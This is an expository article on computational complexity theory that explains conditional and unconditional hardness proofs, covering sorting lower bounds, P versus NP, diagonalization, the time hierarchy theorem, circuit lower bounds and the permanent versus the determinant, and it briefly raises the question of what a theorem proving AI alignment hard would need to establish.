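# Conditional and unconditional proofs of hardness, and what could show that a problem is intrinsically hard

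## What a claim of hardness says

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve a problem. Much of the field consists of attempts to prove that problems are hard. A problem is hard in this sense if no efficient method of some stated kind exists for solving it, even among methods nobody has thought of yet. Decades of failed attempts to find an efficient method can be mistaken for proof that none exists.

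The history of multiplication shows why the confusion is a mistake. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² small multiplications. At a Moscow seminar in 1960, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov mentioned his conjecture that no method could do fundamentally better. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a better method, which people had missed in millennia of multiplying. Multiplying 10a + b by 10c + d seems to need the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. But only the sum of ad and bc is needed, and it equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three products are enough. For long numbers, the trick can be applied again to each half, which reduces the work further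 each time.

Later methods reduced the number of steps to about n log n. Harvey, one of the two mathematicians who reached that bound, describes it as "widely believed to be optimal" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method.

One of researchers' rules of thumb for guessing when a record will stand is that the true answer tends to be a pretty formula. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss this rule half in jest in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*. It wrongly suggested that n log n was final. It also favoured n^2.25 as the cost of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers), a figure that OpenAI had just reached. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a month later OpenAI released a paper arguing that the exponent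 is exactly 9/4, with a proof that a computer has checked in part. If the proof holds, the rule was right in that case. Before OpenAI's papers came out, nobody could have told the two cases apart from the records alone.

### Five parts of the claim

Every method that sorts n items by comparing them two at a time needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons for some starting order. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and log₂ of a number is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give that number.) This hardness claim has a short proof. The claim has five parts: a problem, a model of computation, a resource, a choice of which inputs count, and the word "every". Changing any of them gives a different claim, which may well be false.

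The problem is an infinite family of inputs, in this case lists of every length. Aaronson (2017), in *P =? NP*, explains why theorists insist on this. The number of steps on one particular input varies greatly with the machine and the way the input is written down, but the rate at which that number grows with the input's length mostly changes little. A single input can also be solved trivially, by a program that just prints the right answer.

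The model of computation specifies exactly which steps a method may take. In the sorting claim, a method can learn about the items only by testing which of two is larger. For computation in general, the standard model is the Turing machine, a mathematical description of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. Its details matter less than one might expect, because Turing machines can generally simulate faster designs while at most squaring or cubing the running time (Cook, 2022, *The P versus NP Problem*). Another common model is the Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes input bits of one fixed length. For circuits, one usually counts gates instead of steps.

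The resource is whatever one counts, and a bound on one resource need not carry over to another. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example. Suppose n people want to divide a cake so that each gets a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole by their own valuation. A protocol may ask a person how much a piece is worth to them, or where they would cut to get a piece of a given worth. Edmonds and Pruhs proved that the total number of questions must grow at least as fast as n log n. In 2026, Arndt, Moseley, Im and Pruhs found a protocol in which the number of cuts grows only in proportion to n, but which may ask up to about n² questions about how much a piece is worth. The two results are compatible because the older one did not bound the number of cuts alone.

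A hardness claim also specifies which inputs it covers. Most claims concern the worst case, the input of each length that takes the most steps. Such a claim can be true even if some methods are fast on many inputs. For example, if ten items are already in order, nine comparisons of neighbours confirm it. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it is usually harder to prove. Sorting is unusual in that the bound of log₂(n!) comparisons also holds on average when all starting orders are equally likely.

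To prove an upper bound, it is enough to give one method that solves the problem within a given amount of the resource. Proving a lower bound can be much harder, even for tiny problems, because the proof must show that every method of the stated kind needs at least a given amount. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (Cremer, 2026) used computer search to find a 28-comparison method for this task, matching a lower bound that others had already proved. For the 8th smallest, the minimum is known only to be either 28 or 29. In Cremer's experiments, showing that no method could work within a given number of comparisons took far more computation than finding a method that did.

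### Sorting ten items

The proof of the sorting bound for ten items shows how an argument can apply to methods that nobody has written down.

Ten different items can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so a sorting method that makes at most k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of outcomes. If two starting orders produce the same sequence, the method rearranges both in the same way and leaves at least one of them unsorted. A correct method therefore needs a different sequence for each starting order, so 2^k must be at least 3,628,800. Since 2^21 is only 2,097,152, every correct method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

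This argument applies to every method because it doesn't depend on how a method picks its comparisons. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that a method Ford and Johnson published in 1959 meets the counting bound for every list of up to eleven items, so the bound of 22 comparisons for ten items is exact. For twelve items, the counting argument gives a bound of 29, but 30 comparisons are needed.

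Radix sort, however, sorts without comparing keys. To sort a million six-digit codes, it puts each code into one of ten bins according to its last digit, gathers the bins in order, and repeats this for each digit from the fifth to the first. This takes six passes and reads six million digits, whereas any method that relies on comparisons needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. *CAFS* (2026), a paper on sorting integers on ordinary processors, describes the general version, in which the number of passes grows with the width of the keys.

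The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to radix sort, because reading a decimal digit has ten possible outcomes, while a comparison has two. The same counting argument with ten in place of two shows that sorting a million different codes takes at least 5,565,709 digit readings, so radix sort's six million is close to the best possible in the new model.

On a more realistic model, a machine that handles whole words of bits at once, it is not known whether n keys can always be sorted in time proportional to n. *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks*, a 2026 paper on this model, lists the known results. Radix sort takes linear time when the keys are short, around log n bits, and another method does when they are longer than roughly (log n)² · log log n bits. For lengths in between, the question is open. So even an unconditional bound holds only for its model, and whether it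 applies to an actual computer depends on whether that computer is limited to the steps the model allows.

### Polynomial time, P and NP

For most problems, theorists care less about the exact number of steps than about how fast it grows with the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps on inputs of length n stays below n^k + k for some fixed k. It is exponential if the number grows like 2^n, doubling with each extra symbol. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10³⁰, or some forty trillion years at a billion steps per second.

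Theorists treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible", though the two match only roughly. Cook points out that a program taking n^100 steps is useless even at n = 10, and Aaronson notes that one taking 1.0000001^n steps would be faster than one taking n^1000 at any practical size. Aaronson defends the convention on the empirical grounds that such cases are rare among the problems people care about.

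P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a machine can check in polynomial time when given a solution. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. Another problem in NP is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

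A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, so a fast method for the second gives a fast method for the first. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and many hundreds of other problems are NP-complete too. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would make P equal to NP.

Whether the two classes are equal was still an open question on 3 December 2026. Most theorists believe that they differ, and this belief is a hardness claim with all five parts: for every Turing machine and every polynomial time limit, there is a formula on which the machine gives the wrong answer or exceeds the limit. Fortnow and Gasarch stress how broad "every" is. A proof would have to cover each possible setting of a neural network's weights, along with infinitely many other kinds of algorithm. They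 also note that the worst case might matter little in practice, since P could differ from NP while existing programs still solve the formulas that people need solved.

### Results with and without an assumption

An unconditional result is a theorem that rests on no unproved conjecture. The sorting bound is one example. Another is a theorem that Anthropic proved in November 2026, which Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a network whose gates only add and multiply, and the theorem establishes that any such circuit needs more than polynomially many gates to compute a polynomial called the permanent.

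A conditional result has the form "if this conjecture holds, the problem is hard". Every proof that a problem is NP-complete yields one, with "P differs from NP" as the conjecture. In a well-known cartoon from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness, a researcher tells the boss that they can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. TU Wien's *Garey-Johnson Cartoon Updated* (2018) explains that for thousands of basic problems, computer scientists have neither an efficient algorithm nor a proof that none exists. The famous people's failures are evidence of the "nobody has solved this" kind. The reduction in an NP-completeness proof makes all those failures bear on the same question, because it shows that the new problem is at least as hard as everything they tried.

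Sorting data on disk has both an unconditional and a conditional lower bound. When a list is too long to fit in memory, a sorting method is judged by how many blocks of data it moves between disk and memory. In 1988 Aggarwal and Vitter proved an unconditional lower bound on this number for methods that compare items, and asked whether methods that work on the bits of the numbers being sorted could beat it. In 2019 Farhadi, Hajiaghayi, Larsen and Shi showed that they cannot, over a wide range of block sizes, if a conjecture about communication networks is true. The conjecture is that relay stations that mix messages together can never carry more traffic than stations that only split and forward them.

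In 2026 two groups found networks where mixing does help. That removed the support for the 2019 bound without showing that faster sorting was possible. Li, Li and Liu (2026) then showed that it was, in *Undirected Multiple-Unicast Network Coding and Faster External-Memory Integer Sorting*. They built their own counterexample to the conjecture and turned it into a sorting method that moves fewer blocks than the comparison bound allows, at least when memory holds few blocks. In one case, their main theorem reduces a factor of log B, where B is the number of integers in a block, to (log B)^0.999985. A construction borrowed from OpenAI's later work on multiplication reduces it almost to the square root of log B. Aggarwal and Vitter's 1988 theorem still holds, because it is about sorting by comparisons.

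### Three meanings of "hard"

So far "hard" has meant requiring too much computation. Cook gives the extreme example of deciding which statements about adding whole numbers are true. An algorithm for this exists, but Fischer and Rabin proved, without relying on any conjecture, that it takes doubly exponential time. Any Turing machine that solves the problem must take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case, where n is the length of the statement and c is some constant greater than zero.

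Some problems are even harder, because no algorithm solves them on all inputs, however long it runs. These problems are called undecidable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

In everyday speech a problem is hard when people struggle to work it out, which has little to do with the other two meanings. The smallest number of comparisons that sorts sixteen items is a fixed number that a finite search is certain to find. Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard reference work on sorting, conjectured that it was 45. It was not shown to be 46 until 2022, when Stober and Weiß used a cleverer search and 768 gigabytes of memory. This kind of difficulty also depends on who is doing the work. After two weeks of very hard work, Harvey had understood only a small fraction of the new multiplication paper, while the AI model Claude Fable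 5.1 seemed to take in all of it in a few minutes.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. People who call it hard usually mean that nobody has worked out how to do it, but some researchers have offered theorems as proof that it is hard, or impossible, in a stricter sense. What would a theorem have to establish, and about which systems and methods, to show that alignment is hard no matter what anyone tries or how much effort they put in?

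## Unconditional proofs by diagonalization and counting

In 1936, Alan Turing used diagonalization to prove that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no method can solve it, including methods nobody has invented yet. Diagonalization also shows that some solvable problems take a very long time. Another technique, counting, shows that almost every yes-or-no function of many bits needs an enormous circuit. Neither technique relies on an unproved conjecture.

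### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. Suppose somebody offers a program H that supposedly solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes, and it outputs "stops" or "loops" according to what that program would do on that input. A few lines of extra code are enough to catch H in a mistake:

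1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program Q as its input.
2. Have D use H to predict what Q does when Q's input is Q's own text.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text.

If H outputs "stops" for this last run, D loops. If H outputs "loops", D stops. H is wrong either way.

The argument does not depend on how H works. Someone could amend H with a special rule for D, but the amended H is a different program, and the same recipe produces a new D on which it fails.

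The name "diagonalization" comes from a way of picturing the argument, which goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets in 1891. Imagine a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Its corner might look like this:

| | A's text | B's text | C's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | stops | loops | stops |
| Program B | stops | stops | loops |
| Program C | loops | loops | loops |
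| Program D | loops | loops | stops |

D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It therefore differs from A on A's text, from B on B's text, and so on, so no row of the full table matches D. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have a row, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether programs halt that works for all of them, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program halts. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that programmers have generally known how well-designed programs work, even though no general test exists. The problem also becomes solvable with a time limit. One can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

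### The time hierarchy theorem

In general, there is no way to find out what a program will do that is much faster than running it. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem concerns multitape Turing machines, which store symbols on several tapes and move along each tape at most one cell per step.

If f(n) and g(n) are time limits and f(n) · log f(n) becomes negligible next to g(n) as n grows, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable in time proportional to g(n) but not in time proportional to f(n). This requires g to be easy enough to compute that a machine can keep track of its own time limit. The original version needed a wider gap, with f(n)² in place of f(n) · log f(n). Hennie and Stearns narrowed it a year later by finding a more efficient way for one machine to simulate another.

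The proof puts a time limit on the diagonal argument. A machine D takes as input the text of a machine M, followed by any amount of padding. D simulates M on that entire input and stops after g(n) steps of its own. If M has produced an answer by then, D outputs the opposite answer. Otherwise, D outputs "no".

Now suppose some M solves the same problem as D in f(n) steps. Simulating M takes D about f(n) · log f(n) steps, times a constant that depends on M. With enough padding, g(n) is larger than that, so D completes the simulation and outputs the opposite of M's answer. M is then wrong on that input, which contradicts the assumption.

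It follows that some problems solvable in n³ steps are not solvable in n², and that some problems in P need more than n^100 steps. The theorem also gives a problem that is solvable in about 4^n steps but not in 2^n. This problem is outside P, because every polynomial eventually falls below 2^n. It belongs to EXPTIME, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in at most 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k. This proves, without any assumption, that P and EXPTIME are different classes.

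### Chess on an n-by-n board

The problem in that proof is artificial because it was built to contradict the machines' answers. Showing that a natural problem is hard also requires a reduction.

One problem is to determine whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board with a correspondingly large supply of pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is in EXPTIME and every problem in EXPTIME reduces to it in polynomial time.

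The problem is in EXPTIME because a program can list every position and work backwards from the checkmates. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 2 · 13^(n²) positions, counting whose turn it is. The reductions show that a polynomial-time method for n-by-n chess would solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. An NP-completeness proof has the same form, but its conclusion that a problem is hard rests on the conjecture that P differs from NP instead of on a theorem.

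The number of possible games would not have been enough to prove this. Fraenkel later made the point with nim, in which two players take turns removing counters from one of several piles and whoever takes the last counter wins. Even a moderately sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but it has a very easy winning strategy. The player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Piles of 3, 5 and 6, for example, are 011, 101 and 110, which have two 1s in each column, so a player who leaves them can always win.

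The chess theorem also depends on the absence of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out this rule, so a game on their board can last exponentially long. The rule limits games to polynomially many moves, which a program can search using a polynomial amount of memory. With the rule, the problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial memory. In 1983 Storer proved that determining whether White can force mate within a polynomial number of moves is PSPACE-complete. That version is hard only if P differs from PSPACE, which is conjectured but not proved.

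### Shannon's counting argument

The sorting bound came from counting the starting orders that a correct method must treat differently. Such a count is useless for a yes-or-no problem, because there are only two answers. Claude Shannon counted the problems instead, in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). He was studying networks of switches, but the argument works just as well for Boolean circuits.

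There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every string can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, one for each string, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

A circuit with s gates can be described in about s(2 log₂(s + 20) + 4) bits. The description records each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. Four bits are enough for the type, since there are sixteen possible gates with two inputs. Each source is one of the 20 input bits or one of the s gates, so identifying it takes log₂(s + 20) bits.

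Describing a circuit of 30,900 gates takes about 1,045,400 bits, some 3,000 fewer than the table. Circuits of that size can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^3,000 of the functions. The description becomes as long as the table at about 31,000 gates, so nearly every function on 20 bits needs roughly that many gates or more. The true figure is higher because the description numbers the gates, and there are s! ways to number the same circuit. Allowing for these duplicates raises the bound to nearly 50,000.

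In their lecture notes, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) give general lower and upper bounds on circuit size. As n grows, most functions on n bits need close to 2^n/n gates, and Lupanov proved in 1965 that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function. So nearly all functions are about as hard for circuits as any function can be. They are hard for programs too, since a Turing machine that runs for t steps can be turned into a circuit with about t log t gates.

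But the count doesn't identify a single hard function. Anyone who fills in the table for 20 bits by tossing a coin 1,048,576 times will almost certainly get a hard function, but the count gives no way to prove that it is hard. One could define a specific example as the first table, in numerical order, that no circuit of 30,900 gates computes. This table exists, but the obvious way to find it is to go through some 2^1,045,400 circuits.

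The functions people care about are also far from typical. Every problem in NP has a short description, the program that checks proposed solutions, whereas a typical truth table has no description much shorter than itself. Counting cannot rule out that satisfiability is one of the rare exceptions with small circuits.

### Time and memory

Diagonalization can be more powerful when combined with a good algorithm. The best recent example concerns memory, which complexity theorists call space. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that anything a multitape Turing machine can do in t steps can also be done in space proportional to √(t log t), though it may take far longer. The previous best bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the bound from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

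Williams begins by dividing the run into blocks of b steps. What happens in a block depends only on the machine's state and on short stretches of tape, and a few earlier blocks determine both. Working backwards from the last block therefore gives a tree, in which each node holds about b bits computed from the nodes below it. (Which earlier blocks matter depends on how the machine moves along its tapes. The simulation tries every possible pattern of movement and discards those that turn out to be wrong.)

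The tree can be t/b levels deep. The obvious way to evaluate it stores b bits for every level, or t bits in total, which saves no space. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that reuses the same b bits at every level and adds only about log b bits per level. The total is about b + (t/b) · log b bits, which is smallest when b is near √(t log t).

A lower bound on time follows from this upper bound on space. The space hierarchy theorem, also proved by diagonalization in 1965, shows that machines with more space can solve more problems. Suppose that every problem solvable in space n were also solvable in n^1.9 steps. By Williams's theorem, all of them would then be solvable in space of about √(n^1.9 · log n). This is n^0.95 times a small logarithmic factor, which is less than n for large inputs and would contradict the space hierarchy theorem. The same argument works for any exponent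 below 2.

One problem that needs nearly n² steps is a version of the halting problem with limited space. The task is to decide whether a program stops on a given input without using more than k cells, where the limit is written out as k marks. Before Williams's work, the best lower bounds on time for linear-space problems on general machines were of order n log n.

The theorem surprised many researchers, including Williams. It refuted an assumption that Michael Sipser had used in a conditional result in 1986. Sipser showed that if some problems need a lot of space as well as a lot of time, then a certain kind of randomized algorithm never needs its randomness. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that researchers had by then found weaker assumptions.

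Williams also remarks that it was lucky that Cook and Mertz's algorithm came before the reduction to trees. Without the algorithm, the reduction would have shown only that a better way to evaluate trees would beat a 50-year-old record. Williams thinks that researchers, Williams included, would probably have called this a barrier and might have stopped looking for a better way to evaluate trees.

A much stronger simulation that fits t steps into space t^ε for every ε > 0 would prove that P differs from PSPACE. A natural approach is to apply Williams's method to its own blocks. However, the Cook–Mertz algorithm must evaluate an algebraic extension of each node's function, which takes more than simulating the machine, and nobody knows how to evaluate that extension in small enough space.

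The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has since listed a simulation of one-tape machines in space of about t^(2/5), improving on the old bound of √t. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) gives a simulation of machines that guess or toss coins in space t/√(log t). Williams's method fails for these machines because it recomputes parts of the run, and the coin tosses would have to come out the same each time. Daniel's simulation saves only a factor of about six for a trillion steps, again ignoring constants, and the resulting lower bound on time is only of order n√(log n).

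### From more time to a different kind of machine

The hierarchy theorems compare classes that differ in the amount of one resource, whereas P and NP both allow polynomial time but differ in the kind of machine. NP can also be defined as the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine solves in polynomial time. Such a machine may guess bits as it runs, and it answers "yes" if any sequence of guesses leads to "yes". P versus NP is the question of whether guessing lets a machine solve more problems in polynomial time.

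The diagonal argument fails when we try to build a nondeterministic machine that contradicts every machine in P. The machine has to simulate each of them to the end and then output the opposite answer. But it has a fixed time limit, say n^5 steps, and P includes machines that take n^6 or n^100 steps. It runs out of time before it can finish simulating them, unless guessing can somehow speed up the simulation of an arbitrary machine, and nobody knows how it could. A 1975 result shows that diagonalization alone cannot settle whether P equals NP.

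Researchers have proved only very modest results about guessing, which Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) review in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. In 1983 Paul, Pippenger, Szemerédi and Trotter showed that multitape machines can solve more problems in linear time with guessing than without it. In 2001 Santhanam extended this to time n · √(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1 or less. For every n up to 2^65,536, log* n is at most 5, so the extra factor is less than 2.3. A proof that P differs from NP would have to rule out every polynomial time bound for some problem in NP.

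Strassle and Subercaseaux show that a machine that cannot guess can simulate t steps of one that can, using time 2^(c·t/√(log t)) for some constant c. This improves on trying all the guesses, which takes time exponential in t, but the gap between this upper bound and the known lower bound remains enormous.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't show which. Diagonalization can still help prove new kinds of lower bounds when combined with other ideas. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof that the permanent needs large algebraic circuits splits into two cases and uses diagonalization in one of them.

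## Unconditional proofs for limited kinds of computation

Lower bounds are much easier to prove for restricted models of computation. The sorting bound, for example, covers only methods that compare items. For circuits, theorists have limited the number of layers, banned NOT gates, or replaced logic gates with arithmetic ones. Each restriction has led to strong theorems about natural problems, whereas the best bounds for unrestricted circuits still barely exceed the length of the input.

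### Parity and shallow circuits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A circuit can compute parity by combining the first two bits, then combining the result with the third bit, and so on. Each step uses four gates, each an AND, OR or NOT, so a string of 20 bits takes 19 steps and 76 gates.

That circuit is deep because the first bit's effect passes through 19 steps, one after another. A shallow circuit has a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, however long the input is, but each gate may take any number of inputs. NOT gates on the input bits aren't counted.

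A two-layer circuit needs exponentially many gates to compute parity. Suppose many ANDs feed one OR. If an AND outputs 1 on some string but doesn't depend on one of the bits, flipping that bit changes the parity without changing the circuit's output. So every AND that ever outputs 1 must depend on all n bits, which means it outputs 1 on exactly one string. Half of all strings have parity 1, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) ANDs, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits.

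A circuit with a third layer needs far fewer gates. It splits the 100 bits into ten groups of ten. The bottom layer has 1,024 ORs for each group, one for every pattern of ten bits. Each of the 512 ANDs in the middle layer uses these ORs to detect one combination of group parities, and a single OR on top combines the results. The total is 10,753 gates.

In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. In 1986 Johan Håstad found nearly the exact number of gates required. A circuit of depth d needs about 2^(c · n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where c is a constant of roughly 1/10.

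The proof uses random restrictions, which leave a few of the input bits free and set the others by coin toss. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0, so gates with many inputs nearly always become constant, and gates with few inputs lose most of their inputs. Parity doesn't get simpler, because the restricted function is still the parity of the free bits, or its opposite.

Håstad's switching lemma quantifies how much the circuit shrinks. If each bit is left free with probability p, an OR of ANDs with at most w inputs each can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with fewer than s inputs each, except with probability at most (5pw)^s. The gates in the next layer up are also ANDs, so the new ANDs can be merged into them, and the circuit loses a layer.

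Now suppose a circuit of depth d with fewer than 2^s gates computes parity:

1. Leave each bit free with probability 1/10. Some choice leaves every gate in the bottom layer with fewer than s inputs.
2. Leave each remaining bit free with probability 1/(10s). The lemma then fails for any one gate with probability at most 2^(−s). There are fewer than 2^s gates, so some choice works for all of them at once, and one layer disappears.
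3. Repeat the second step until two layers are left. About n/(10 · (10s)^(d−2)) bits are still free.
4. The remaining circuit computes the parity of those bits, so its bottom gates must look at all of them. But each has fewer than s inputs. The number of free bits must therefore be less than s, which means that s is greater than n^(1/(d−1))/10.

For a million bits and three layers, this rough calculation gives 2^100 gates. The deep circuit needs fewer than four million.

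Parity is about as easy as a problem can be, so the theorem shows that shallow circuits are weak, not that parity is hard. For other problems, the lower bounds in such models come close to the number of steps the obvious method takes. One example is the problem of deciding whether some pair among n lists of bits has no 1 in the same place. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) proves that shallow circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates when the lists have n^ε bits each.

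### Circuits without NOT gates

A monotone circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, so changing an input bit from 0 to 1 can never change its output from 1 to 0. The clique problem is to decide whether a network contains k people who are all friends with one another. A monotone circuit can solve it because adding a friendship cannot break up such a group.

In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that monotone circuits for clique need at least n^(c log n) gates for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. Here n is the number of people, and the clique size k grows slowly with n. Two years later Alon and Boppana raised the bound to about 2^((n/log n)^(1/3)) for larger cliques, again up to a constant in the exponent.

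Razborov's method replaces each gate's output with a cruder function, which only checks whether at least one of a limited number of small groups is a clique. It then tests the circuit on two kinds of network. In the first, k people are all friends and there are no other friendships. In the second, everybody belongs to one of k−1 camps and is friends with exactly the people in other camps. Any k people must include two from the same camp, who aren't friends, so the second kind has no clique of size k. Each replacement introduces errors on only a tiny share of these networks, but the function that replaces the circuit's final output is wrong on a large share of them, so the circuit must have very many gates.

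Clique is NP-complete, so a similar bound for circuits with NOT gates would prove that P differs from NP. But Razborov showed in the same year that a bound for monotone circuits doesn't always carry over to circuits with NOT gates. His example was the problem of deciding whether n people can fill n jobs, given which jobs each person can do. It has a well-known polynomial-time algorithm, and hence polynomial-size circuits, but monotone circuits for it need more than polynomially many gates. In 1988 Éva Tardos found a problem in P for which the gap between monotone and general circuit size is exponential.

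### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

Shallow circuits become more powerful with gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of a fixed number m. With m = 2, one such gate followed by a NOT gate computes parity. ACC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of this kind can solve with a fixed number of layers.

In 1987 Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved strong bounds for the case where m is prime. But for m = 6, theorists could not even rule out that ACC0 contains all of NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a machine can check in exponential time when given an exponentially long solution. In 2010 Ryan Williams, who later proved the theorem about time and memory, proved that ACC0 does not contain all of NEXP.

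Williams began with an algorithm. It decides whether an ACC0 circuit outputs 1 on any of its 2^n possible inputs, and it is somewhat faster than trying them all. The lower bound follows by contradiction:

1. Suppose NEXP is contained in ACC0. The hierarchy theorem for machines that guess supplies a problem that such a machine can solve in about 2^n steps but not in substantially fewer.
2. Under the assumption, every "yes" answer to this problem has a solution with a short description, namely a small ACC0 circuit that outputs any requested bit of the solution.
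3. A machine can guess this small circuit instead of the whole solution. To check it, the machine must confirm that none of about 2^n simple conditions fails. This amounts to showing that another ACC0 circuit never outputs 1.
4. Williams's algorithm does this in substantially fewer than 2^n steps, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem.

A modest improvement on exhaustive search was therefore enough to prove a lower bound. In October 2026 OpenAI provided a much larger improvement with an algorithm for satisfiability with at most three variables per clause. On n variables and proportionally many clauses, it takes about 2^(n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that this implies a bound for unrestricted circuits. Some problem solvable in exponential time, with NP questions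 answered in one step, needs at least on the order of n√(log n) gates for infinitely many input lengths.

### Unrestricted circuits

Shannon showed that nearly every function on n bits needs about 2^n/n gates, but his argument doesn't identify a specific one. Theorists therefore look for lower bounds on explicit functions, such as those a polynomial-time program can compute.

The standard method is gate elimination. One sets an input bit to a value that makes several gates redundant, shows that a smaller problem of the same kind remains, and repeats. If each of the n input bits accounts for at least three gates, the circuit has at least about 3n gates. Counting a fixed number of gates per bit can only give a bound of the form C · n. *Boolean Circuit Complexity and Two-Dimensional Cover Problems* (2025) notes that the best known C was still small.

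Norbert Blum proved a circuit lower bound of 3n in 1984, and Li and Yang set a record of 3.1n in 2022. Mishra and Santhanam raised it to 3.5n in 2026, and to nearly 4n in a revision dated 3 November. These bounds hold for circuits that can use any gate with two inputs. Later that month, Yianni and Allahyar proved a bound of about 2.43n for satisfiability with three variables per clause in *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026).

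For an input of a million bits, 4n is four million gates. Ignoring constants, n√(log n) is about 4.5 million. Using circuits to prove that P differs from NP would require a lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial in n.

### The permanent and the determinant

The most dramatic lower bound of 2026 is about algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply. It concerns two polynomials that look almost the same. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, compares them on this matrix:

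| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

There are six ways to choose three entries so that each row and column contains exactly one. The products are 1·5·9 = 45, 2·6·7 = 84, 3·4·8 = 96, 3·5·7 = 105, 2·4·9 = 72 and 1·6·8 = 48. The permanent is the sum of all six products, 450. The determinant is the sum of the first three minus the sum of the last three, 225 − 225 = 0.

An n-by-n matrix has n! such products, but the determinant can be found without computing them all. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so most of the entries can be turned into zeros. Here, subtracting four times the first row from the second and seven times the first row from the third gives the rows (1, 2, 3), (0, −3, −6) and (0, −6, −12). The third row is now twice the second, so the determinant is 0. This method takes about n³ steps. It fails for the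 permanent because subtracting rows can change the permanent's value. The two subtractions above change it from 450 to 72. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps.

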